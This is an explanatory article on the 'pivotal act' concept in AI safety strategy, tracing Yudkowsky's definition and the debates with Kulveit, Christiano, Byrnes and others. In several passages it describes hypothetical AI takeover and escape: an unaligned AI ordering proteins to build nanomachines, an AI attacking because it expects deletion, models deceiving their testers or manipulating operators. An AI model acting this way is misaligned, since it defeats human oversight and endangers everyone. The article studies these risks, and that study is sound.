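# Pivotal acts in AI safety strategy, and how far the idea rests on trust in developers

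## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single action that secures humanity against the danger from advanced AI, or makes that outcome much more likely. People who use the term usually picture a company or a state using a very capable AI to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term. The idea is contentious, largely because it gives enormous power to whoever gets the AI first. How reasonable it looks therefore depends a good deal on whether the leading AI developers would be honest about what their systems can do and restrained in using them.

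Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. AI far beyond that level is usually called superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI reliably do what its developers intend, without catastrophic side effects. The worry is that a highly capable AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal very effectively. In the standard illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. That would be an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of what the future could have held.

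### The definition and its guard

Yudkowsky set out the concept on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote much of the material on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their negative counterparts are existential catastrophes, and the term "astronomically significant events" covers both. Nearly everything that matters to next year's economy makes little difference over a billion years, so the definition leaves only what decides whether there is a good future at all. An easier test to apply, from the same article, is whether an act upsets the gameboard, meaning that it drastically changes the best strategy for people working on the problem.

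Yudkowsky called the term "guarded", meaning that readers should resist stretching it. The temptation he had in mind arises when, for example, a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. Some applicants will propose writing about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles, because that is much easier than working out how to make something smarter than its makers safe. They can argue that this bears on extinction because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if each step is true, the research is one small input among a great many to the "friendliness of nations toward each other", and the funder has paid for ordinary economics presented as work on preventing extinction.

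A harder case is the theorem-proving oracle. In a dialogue that Arbital summarises, Alice and Bob look for a safe way to use an AI they do not trust. They keep finding ways it could escape or manipulate them, so they tighten the restrictions until it may only output formal proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the humans learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as a powerful AI can get. It would also be useful to mathematicians, and mathematics is useful for alignment. Yudkowsky still denies that it is pivotal, because it would leave the strategic situation unchanged, with alignment unsolved and other projects still building AI. He accepted that the oracle might have a clever use nobody had thought of, and wrote that MIRI would make the device a research priority if someone found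 one.

The article also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among the events that do not count as pivotal acts, along with curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Such a proof would not solve alignment or change the competition between AI projects, however great an achievement it would be in mathematics.

The example of the fifty researchers contrasts with this, although the AI is again restricted. Its makers bar it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can design molecular machinery. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they use the device on fifty researchers. The software runs 10,000 times faster than the researchers' biological brains, so a century of work takes under four days. If the next AI project is a month behind, the fifty have more than 800 years of their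 own time to solve alignment and check the answer.

The uploaded researchers might still fail, and Arbital is explicit that uploading them saves nobody by itself. It counts as pivotal because, without it, the same researchers would be racing everyone else at equal speed. The uploads would also be the only ones in existence, whereas the oracle adds some theorems to a world that already produces them, so the uploads' effect on the outcome would not depend on adding to a large shared pool of work.

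The deck of cards analogy puts this reasoning into rough numbers. A dealer turns over cards one at a time. Most cards stand for ordinary AI products, which may be impressive or profitable but do not stop the game. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome for humanity, and a black ace is a disaster. The game continues until an ace or some other card stops it, so changing the number of ordinary cards or dealing 1% slower makes no difference to how it ends.

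A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues after it. It moves the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold improvement. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% improves the odds by a factor of about 1.04. Yudkowsky calls such a card "highly desirable", and on his view of the stakes it would be worth more than almost anything else a person could do. But it isn't pivotal, because the players face the same game as before and should play it in the same way.

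The metaphor also has a joker, which permanently prevents any ace from coming up. Drawing the joker would be astronomically significant but not necessarily good, because a civilisation that can never have superintelligence gives up the red aces as well as the black ones.

The article gives no threshold between one point and eighty, but it names two borderline cases: a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120. Both would change a great deal, but neither would clearly change which ace comes up. The definition is therefore clear only for extreme cases, and most real policies fall between them.

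Yudkowsky also wanted the concept to help choose what kind of limited AI to build. Making an AI perfectly safe is trivial if it need not do anything important, and his examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The design problem is to find an act big enough to matter but narrow enough that an AI built only for that act is much safer than one built to do anything.

### How the meaning narrowed

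The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters too. The first version of the Arbital article listed an unaligned AI taking over the universe as a pivotal event, alongside the uploads. This caused confusion when people discussed how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the article so that "pivotal act" covered only acts with good outcomes.

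The timing mattered because the term was just reaching a wider audience. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the Arbital article to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the idea only from 2020, and much more often after MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021. LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, has an index of writing on the subject called *Pivotal Acts*. The first post listed is a long dialogue on alignment between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, dated 15 November 2021. Raemon suspects that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

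Common use of the term is narrower than Arbital's in one way and looser in another. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes preventing the rise of all hostile superintelligences, fast uploads, and a large enhancement of human intelligence. In common use, only the first counts, and a pivotal act is one that shuts down every dangerous rival project. The usual example is Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs", the destruction of the chips that train AI. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer for newcomers, sets an even weaker standard, under which significantly delaying AI progress is enough. By that standard, a human attack on a single AI laboratory might qualify. The explainer adds that Yudkowsky meant only acts that use powerful AI. Arbital does not quite support this, since it lists enhanced human intelligence without tying it to AI.

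Raemon was bothered most by stretching the term "pivotal act" to cover delay. A few extra years only postpone the outcome. One commenter on the post replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that uses the time. If some project would reliably succeed provided that humanity survives six years past the arrival of AGI, then an act that delays the danger by six years is enough. The same commenter preferred acts that hold off the danger for as long as necessary, because confident schedules for unprecedented inventions often fail.

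People who use the broad and narrow senses of the term can disagree without noticing that they mean different things. Suppose a company promises to use its AGI to run fifty researchers at high speed and to leave its competitors alone. Someone who learned the term from Arbital would say the company has announced a pivotal act, while someone who learned it from online argument would say it has renounced them, since every rival is still at work. If the second person then objects that pivotal acts are aggression, the first will think this includes running a research team. When the first replies that humanity's best hope is a pivotal act, the second hears a call to sabotage other people's data centres. Something like this was happening by November 2023, when Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complained that many people equate the concept with a dystopian plan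 to take over the world with AGI.

Objections about force and consent apply fully to the narrow sense of "pivotal act" but only sometimes to the broad one, so confusing the two tends to make the narrow sense look easier to defend. A defender who responds to these objections with the uploads example, then returns to the chips example afterward, has not answered them.

### Does the term mislead?

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who works on alignment and complex systems, thinks people would reason better without the term "pivotal act". Commenting under Raemon's post, he argued that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroics, though people mostly make complex systems safe in other ways. His example is a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points, with layers of defence that stop one failure from causing the next. Kulveit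 grants that heroics can work, since a SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down would have prevented the disaster. But most of the nuclear industry's safety comes from other measures, and he expects the same of AI. He also challenged people to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the world of 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action along the way. He found Kulveit's points too general to help. A rule that heroics seldom matter doesn't help people recognize an exception, he argued, and in this case people who trust the rule too far die. He also dismissed the lack of precedents, because AGI is itself unprecedented. He added that concrete acts feel harder to think about than gradual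 improvement only because concreteness forces people to face the trade-offs.

In his answer, Kulveit accepted that the present course, if simply extrapolated, ends in catastrophe, but he rejected the claim that there is no gradual way to turn from it. He expected developers to want parts of alignment as AI systems become more powerful, because aligned systems perform better. Such pressures could change the course without any event that looks important at the time, though he did not claim that they would be enough.

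Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* treats the division between "weak acts" and "pivotal acts" as one of a set of either-or distinctions. Another separates weak AI systems, which will not kill anyone but will not help solve alignment, from strong systems, which could help but will kill by default. If the world really divides this way, lessons from the weak side do not carry over to the strong side. Kulveit suspects that people who accept one of these distinctions easily come to accept the rest.

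By Arbital's own arithmetic, eighty improvements of one percentage point each would raise the chance of success as much as the pivotal card does, yet the guarded definition excludes all of them. That is reasonable when judging grant proposals, since nobody should claim credit for all eighty improvements after contributing one. But the definition also leaves out the possibility that many small improvements could together make the world safe. Andrew Critch calls this a "pivotal process", which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes as many acts by many people and institutions.

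The power plant analogy, however, is weaker than it looks, because a plant has one operator and its layers of defence cover the whole site. AI has many developers, and if a single careless project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, measures that make 95 out of 100 developers careful are not enough. Something must also stop the other five from causing one, and whether that is a single act or the combined effect of many rules matters less than whether it works. This part of Bensinger's argument holds even if his confidence about smooth paths is misplaced.

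Raemon made a similar point in the same thread, arguing that people who dislike the frame should stop using the term rather than redefine it. Raemon thought the term was useful for asking whether a plan actually gets humanity out of the period in which some project could kill everyone, since many plans sound helpful but would not achieve that even when combined. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking what safe end is intended, but still doubted the claim that small changes don't add up.

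### Superiority and the seizure of power

Discussions of pivotal acts often include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. It differs from a pivotal act because it is a position, which its holder may never use. It is also relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. An AI developer's advantage therefore depends as much on its lead, the time until the next project reaches the same capability, as on the AI itself.

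Domination also requires more than destruction, because the dominant party has to be safe from counterattack. An AI that wiped out humanity and was itself destroyed in the process would have caused an existential catastrophe without holding a decisive strategic advantage.

A pivotal act need not begin with such an advantage. The fifty researchers do not dominate anyone when the software starts running, though they may well be able to after a few subjective centuries. Seizing power does not amount to a pivotal act either. A faction that used AI to take over one country would leave every other country's AI projects running and as dangerous as before.

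In the narrow sense, though, the three are very similar. Suppose an AI can locate any large computing cluster on Earth and disable it before the owners can respond. Its developer holds something near a decisive strategic advantage, subject to what nuclear-armed states might do about it. The developer performs a pivotal act if it disables the clusters that are training dangerous systems and then gives up the capability, but it seizes power if it goes on to disable the computers of banks and governments until they obey. The first hour of both plans could be identical, down to the list of targets and the public statement about protecting humanity. Both plans use the same AI abilities and differ in what the developer intends and does afterwards. Outsiders would have to judge the developer's intentions before they could see its later actions.

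## Why might a careful AGI project need one?

The argument for a pivotal act starts from a project that has done everything right. Its developers have built an AGI, they can align it well enough to use it, and they have no wish to rule anyone. Yudkowsky argues that they would still have to interfere with the rest of the world, because someone less careful will soon build the same thing. He gave his reasons in a conversation that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021, and again in points 4 to 6 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. They amount to four steps:

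1. An unaligned AGI, once it is powerful enough, would kill everyone.
2. The ability to build one spreads. Two years after the first actor can destroy the world, about five others can.
3. One safe project does not stop an unsafe one.
4. So the first project must use its AGI to stop the rest while few others have one.

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky estimated the time available at three months to two years. He called this the best case, in which people have already solved many other social problems, and he gave no calculation for the estimate. The period ends when too many actors hold AGI code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. Two or three projects might have such code well before then, so the first project's lead over its nearest rival could be shorter than this period, perhaps only a matter of weeks.

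During this period the AGI exists, but its owners can still decide not to make it dangerously smart. The first step therefore concerns AGI scaled well past human level. An AI that matches a good engineer isn't necessarily lethal.

### "Burn all GPUs"

In the version of this example that Yudkowsky described to Ngo, an AGI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU (the type of chip that trains AI) on Earth and do nothing else. He says he does not advocate this. The task would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to find their targets in a very complicated environment. He had in mind another act that he thought easier but did not say what it was. Like every act he considers strong enough, it lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered seriously in politics.

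In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the example of burning all GPUs to gauge how powerful an AI would need to be. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of what a project would need to be able to do to prevent someone else from destroying the world. He says it must be an overestimate, because otherwise burning the GPUs would be the least demanding act that works, and he would have to recommend it. He also tests proposals for aligning AI by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many quickly fail, because the AI they would produce is either too weak for the task or strong enough but no longer easy to align. Yudkowsky denies that any AI too weak to be dangerous could do the job.

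Shutting down the world's GPUs is meant to overestimate the power the real act would need, but nobody else can check this properly while that act stays secret. The example also assumes that the chips' owners will resist. Shutting down the GPUs against their owners' wishes takes something like nanotechnology, whereas governments that had agreed to a shutdown could send inspectors. The power a pivotal act needs therefore depends partly on how many people the project can persuade.

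### Would an unaligned AGI kill everyone?

Yudkowsky's usual illustration is an AI with an internet connection that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory for more advanced machinery. He offers this as a lower bound, since a mind much smarter than his would presumably find something better. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they would not survive the first serious failure here. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard for success, in that he would accept an AGI that performs the pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

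Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, accepts much of this in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. If extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, he thinks people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future.

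Christiano rejects the idea that the danger would arrive suddenly. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research and development. In the second case, the dangerous AI would appear in a world that already had many other capable AIs and defences they had helped to build.

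The argument needs only a substantial chance of catastrophe from each careless project, not certainty, provided that there are several such projects. Christiano's picture of gradual change is a stronger objection to the argument's later assumption that a safe AI in one place gives no protection against an unsafe one elsewhere.

### How fast would the ability spread?

Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker actors will be able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. If all the powerful actors held back together, he thinks they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

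In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc judges this step "probably wrong". The resources needed to train the most advanced models have grown exponentially since 2022, and making and running those models takes close cooperation among many hundreds of thousands of people. lc argues that existing governments could therefore hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious about it, even as algorithms improved. As evidence, lc cites Yudkowsky's own book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the book's website, a country that understood the threat would have "no incentive" to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty, out of fear for its own people.

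One commenter replied that lc had misread the step. On the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky claimed that people can't hold off on building AGI for a very long time, because eventually someone in a small country with enough GPUs will build it, but a treaty would still help a great deal. This is a fair reading of the text, and it makes the ban consistent with the older argument, since a ban attempts the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky named as the exception.

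Even so, lc's objection weakens the forecast of "five others within two years", which assumes that governments do little. If governments could limit the number of actors for ten years, the first project would have much longer to find an alternative to acting alone. In July 2026, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen proposed something similar, a deal between all the major powers that would stretch the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

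Christiano warns against assuming that such deals will happen. Keeping everyone from building powerful AI requires a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. However, people probably undercount the technologies that societies have chosen not to pursue, since a technology that nobody deploys leaves little to study.

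### Could a safe leader protect everyone else?

The third step, read literally, is close to a truism. An AI that is merely harmless would not stop Facebook AI Research, Yudkowsky's example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. Critics instead dispute whether a safe project could use a strong AI to protect people from its rivals' mistakes without shutting those rivals down.

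Christiano thinks a careful project could reduce the danger from unaligned AI without a pivotal act. Its aligned AIs would advance alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. They would also use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned AIs already do the profitable work, an escaped AI can earn less money. If they have made computers hard to break into, it can steal fewer of them, and if they have improved the equipment of armies and police forces, it has less of an advantage in a fight.

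Bensinger, of MIRI, objected in a discussion with Christiano that matching the power of unaligned AIs is not enough. If attacking is easier than defending, people would still die even if the aligned systems were exactly as capable as the strongest unaligned ones five years after AGI arrived. Christiano answered that weapons of mass destruction would gradually get easier to make, and that states would respond with protective technology, laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually a strong world government. He also thought calendar years were the wrong measure, because once AIs do most of the world's thinking, a few years could contain as much research and negotiation as centuries do now.

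Deterrence is another possibility. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) summarises the case that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into a permanent advantage. With the right stabilising measures, they argue, such threats could keep every state from rushing ahead. But threatening sabotage does not work against a project that nobody has noticed, or an AI that has already escaped. A careful project would face the same threat, because a state that fully controls a superintelligence frightens other states as much as one that loses control of it.

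Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, examined the defensive side in 2022. In reply to Christiano, he described three situations in which aligned AIs would leave free energy for an unaligned one:

- People may not trust their AI enough. They may believe it is aligned and still refuse to let it secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself, though an escaped AI would do such things without asking anyone.
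- A defence may break laws or cost too much. His example is a swarm of defensive nanobots that could stop a hostile swarm only by spreading through the biosphere, harming wildlife and crossing borders. He doubts that people would release it.
- The attacker may want something that no human wants, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. The defenders then have to prevent it, and preventing it may be much harder than doing it.

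Byrnes adds that an out-of-control AGI can steal, lie and start wars or pandemics, and that it doesn't need to get different groups of people to agree. The passage is from his introduction to the subject, and Max Ra quoted it in a forum comment.

The first two situations arise because the defenders are careful and law-abiding. A leading developer that respects borders and asks permission is less likely to abuse its AI, but it also leaves more openings for an AI that does neither. One person who replied to Byrnes concluded that something a lot like a pivotal act may be the only way to close some of these openings. Another commenter, who supported Christiano's programme, worried that an intelligent attacker goes for the weakest point, so defenders must do a lot of work for each bit of extra safety. The same commenter noted that conflict gives great powers a reason to improve their computer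 security, but not their defences against a plague that kills everyone, because none of them wants to release one.

More recent work breaks the problem down by type of threat. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* starts from the "many-to-one" problem, that defenders must secure many vulnerabilities while an attacker needs only one. If AI gave defenders a decisive advantage in the most important areas, the world could rely less on measures that are hard to coordinate, such as pauses. The paper also considers AIs that attack before they are strong enough to win. An AI might gamble on a small chance of success because it expects its developers to delete it, or it might overestimate itself. The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar point about models that their developers will replace within months. Failed attacks would give people a warning and some practice, which they don't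 get in Yudkowsky's scenario.

Computer security also provides some evidence that AI can help defenders. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc describes AI models that could, by April 2026, read an application's entire source code overnight, test dozens of unusual cases and help to patch what they found. Much of the benefit came from thorough work, including improvements that lc would never have bothered to make. But defenders can often fix a software flaw within hours of finding it, which nobody can do for the human immune system, and an attacker can choose biology instead. A plan that relies on defence must therefore work against every kind of attack that could kill everyone, and success in computer security is weak evidence that it would.

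### Does the task fall to the first project?

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that "somebody" has to prevent the world's destruction. He arrived at an AGI project by elimination, reasoning that if people could prevent this without superintelligence, they could do it now, and he knew of no act within human power that would be enough. The fourth step therefore depends on his pessimism about ordinary politics as well as on the first three steps.

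Christiano objects that an AI company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks preferring this route to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and that Yudkowsky has not earned that confidence. A strict international policy on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be. In a separate exchange, he complained that people at MIRI seemed to expect a strong world government to come from an AI laboratory sooner than from gradual political change, and had never argued for this surprising view.

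This is Christiano's best point, because he accepts that the danger is real and still rejects the remedy. The political route is still hard, and Christiano himself lists reasons to expect governments to fail. But anyone who gives politics a 10% chance of working has to compare that with the chance that the first project aligns its AGI, overpowers everyone else without starting a war, and then behaves well.

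Some commenters traced the disagreement to the speed of AI progress. If a single AI can rapidly become far more powerful than the rest of the world, people have to stop every unaligned AI from doing so, and having good AIs elsewhere helps little. If progress is gradual, a pivotal act is less necessary but also harder to perform, because slightly weaker AIs have already taken the opportunities it would exploit. But a commenter on lc's essay suggested that even if progress is gradual, risk may stay close to zero through many small improvements and then climb steeply, so that one ordinary upgrade separates a harmless model from one that deceives its testers and escapes.

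### Time pressure inside the winning project

*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, a forum post first titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", argues that the first project may not have all the time it needs, even if it succeeds and no rival threatens it any more.

The post's main scenario assumes favourable conditions for the project. A group of people has raised its own intelligence in stages, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of its members. They build a limited AI that runs their minds as software, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the threat from competitors. They can then take as long as they like to design a second AI, a "sovereign" that will reorganise the world. The limited AI guarantees that the sovereign will pursue whatever goal they give it. The group launches the sovereign by majority vote,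 and a majority can also take away a member's vote in case the enhancement has side effects.

The newest generation then realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude the newest members. The group already has a popular design for the sovereign with no known faults, which it had planned to study for a long time. The newest members now have a reason to launch the sovereign immediately, accepting some risk of a hidden flaw to avoid losing control to people with different values. They are also the most capable members of the group, and probably the most persuasive. They can even argue honestly for haste, for example by citing the danger that the limited AI will manipulate everyone.

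Hidden flaws do occur in such designs. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, one prominent version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years. A group clever enough to build a sovereign would not necessarily find the flaw in its goal, because that takes a different skill, just as a group that can put a person on the moon may not be able to predict how the moon programme will change society.

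Internal pressure can arise even when everyone is sincere and well informed. In a second scenario, ordinary people control the limited AI, and a launch needs two thirds of the votes in a referendum. A majority supports one goal for the sovereign, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stands at 70% and falls by one point a year, the majority can still win after three years but not after four, so it has a reason to hurry.

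The scenarios show that this could happen, but not how likely it is. The first in particular depends on many specific conditions. The post accepts this, but argues that a single plausible path is enough to refute the claim that analysis of an AI's goals can safely wait until after a pivotal act. A project could reduce the pressure by fixing a long minimum delay in advance, but only if no later majority could repeal it.

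The original title led to an argument about what counts as a pivotal act. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act is not pivotal unless it buys ample time. Martin Randall replied with Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which counts even though they might fail. Wentworth marked his agreement, but the author still changed the title because Arbital's definition covers only good events, and the limited AI might be a disaster if it helped someone implement a terrible goal. Another commenter observed that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

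To separate the two questions, the author added a case in which the act is clearly good. An AI authorised by the UN Security Council shuts down every unauthorised project, just before one of them would almost certainly have killed everyone. Internal pressure then forces a quick choice between many goals for a sovereign, one of which would lead to humanity's slow and painless extinction. The shutdown is pivotal by Arbital's definition because it turns near-certain death into a good chance of survival, but it still leaves little time to choose a goal.

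### If every developer meant well

Good intentions don't affect the first step, because an AI's behaviour depends on how its developers trained it, not on what they hoped for. They affect the second only partly. Developers who kept their methods private and guarded their models against theft would slow the spread of AGI, but chips would still get cheaper and other researchers would still rediscover the methods.

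The third step still holds because well-meaning people make mistakes. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's six projects, the first and five others, has a 95% chance of judging correctly whether its AI is safe to scale up. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous system. Sharing their safety research would improve these odds, unless all six came to rely on the same faulty test.

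The fourth step depends most on the other developers. If they would disclose their progress truthfully and stop when shown good evidence of danger, the first project could show them the evidence and would not need to overpower them. If they would lie about having stopped, the first project would need either force or governments able to inspect them. Even honest developers might not stop. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained of large AI groups whose leaders openly disdained all talk of AGI safety. Such leaders could sincerely believe that the danger is imaginary, report everything they do, and train the system anyway.

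## How capable would the AI have to be?

A project whose rivals will not stop voluntarily needs an AI strong enough to stop them. If a fairly weak AI could do this, the project could test it thoroughly and survive its mistakes. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says there are none. His critics think he overlooks what AI could do before it becomes dangerous, or what governments could do with a little help from AI.

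### Why Yudkowsky rules out weak acts

*AGI Ruin* sets three conditions for a weak pivotal act. The AI must be "passively safe", meaning too weak to do great harm even if its goals are wrong. The act must stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And the act must be something people can't already do, or they wouldn't need to wait for the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks no act meets all three. People can't stop every AGI project today, because the other developers want to continue and are about as capable as anyone who might oppose them. An AI that overcame this resistance would have solved a problem that people had not come close to solving, and he thinks any AI able to do that is dangerous if misaligned. His example of a safe but useless plan is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. A careless company would still destroy the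 world six months later. If someone stopped that company, an open-source group might do it after a year.

Yudkowsky's argument has a gap. Some tasks are beyond people because they take too many hours, not because they require too much insight. Thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could check all the world's important software for flaws or search shipping records for smuggled chips. Yudkowsky would ask how this work stops every rival. Nobody has given a full answer, but he has not shown that no answer exists.

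He also points out that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one. In one forum debate, a participant went further, arguing that if a workable act were within human ability, someone would already be carrying it out. Another replied that this reasoning would make all invention impossible. The failed search is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but only a small community has searched.

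Yudkowsky doubts that a project could avoid the problem by building an AI that is very strong at one task and incapable of anything else. He compares this to training a system to drive red cars, which also teaches it to drive blue ones because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. Developers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still have the ability. Similarly, he expects an AI that can design machines to destroy chips to have most of what it needs to design machines that kill people. Its safety would then depend on design features that people must actively maintain, as with a nuclear reactor core.

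The AI would also be hard to train. Developers usually run a system, score what it does and adjust it, but they can't do this with behaviour that would kill them. They have to train the AI at a safe level of ability and hope that its good behaviour carries over to a dangerous level. They also can't rehearse the act itself, as a program can practise Go over millions of games, because people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs.

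Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the point when an AI is first capable enough that a serious error kills everyone. Experiments on weaker systems help, but some problems may appear only in more capable ones, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. If that deception appears around the middle of the sequence of problems, about half of them would first appear after it.

These points about training explain why a strong pivotal act would be so risky, but they don't show that every useful act is strong. That claim rests on the weaker argument about what people can't do for themselves.

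### An AI that does the alignment research

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed a different kind of pivotal act, in which an AI could make progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AI systems to become much better than people at understanding the world before they became much better at seeking power. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete with one another, whereas developers train AI systems largely on intellectual tasks. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had wide knowledge but little tendency to pursue goals, and its output became incoherent when it ran for long. Ngo imagined a scientific AI that could plan and interpret experiments lasting a few days but would become incoherent over a month.

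Yudkowsky replied that alignment research is a particularly dangerous task to give an AI. An AI designing nanomachines has to think mainly about molecules, while an AI solving alignment would have to write AI code and probably understand human psychology in great detail. A project that could trust an AI with those subjects could perform some easier pivotal act first. He called the plan a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI able to build a fully aligned AI would have to be fully aligned already.

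He accepted that limiting how long an AI can keep track of its work is a sensible precaution, but he did not think it would be enough, because an AI trained within a limit may still be able to exceed it. One language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text) turned out to handle about 4,000.

Ngo also suggested an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this would help a little at most, because the danger comes from how powerful the plan is. A computer can safely print "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that doesn't tell Richard how. To write a plan that works, an AI has to anticipate obstacles and steer around them, including obstacles created by people, so it would already have the dangerous skill. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people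 who read its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

The chicken-and-egg objection is convincing if one AI has to deliver a complete solution that people must take on trust, but weaker if AI produces the research in small pieces that people can check. Ngo's proposal therefore depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it.

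Neither of them discussed another gap at length. A solution to alignment protects people from a careless rival only if the rival uses it. If the method is cheap and reliable, most companies will probably adopt it, since they don't want AI that disobeys them. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary may not bother. In that case the first project would still need another way to protect people, though it could now use an AI it had good reason to trust.

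### Mathematics as a test

Ngo chose mathematics as a clearer case, and he and Yudkowsky found some agreement there. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem-prover that did not pursue goals in the world. He said he would try to build one if aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers.

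He thought science was more dangerous to automate because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientific AI must also form hypotheses about the real world, which includes people and the AI itself, and it has to plan actions for their consequences when it designs experiments. He accepted that an AI which only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than one doing active research, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that ability.

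In a later conversation about scientific reasoning, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement. Ngo made an "advance prediction" that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". They used "shallow" to mean combining a very large number of learned patterns, without general reasoning that would transfer to other tasks. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, but noted that "Go has fallen and Math has not". He would have been very surprised if frontier mathematics had proved harder for AI than nanotechnology.

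Yudkowsky was more sceptical about science. He could imagine an AI doing good science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he did not expect it. He thought inventing nanotechnology would require an AI to discard old assumptions and invent new concepts in unfamiliar fields, and he asked why an AI that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans. Ngo said that going through these steps made Yudkowsky's position more compelling to him. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, leaving more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

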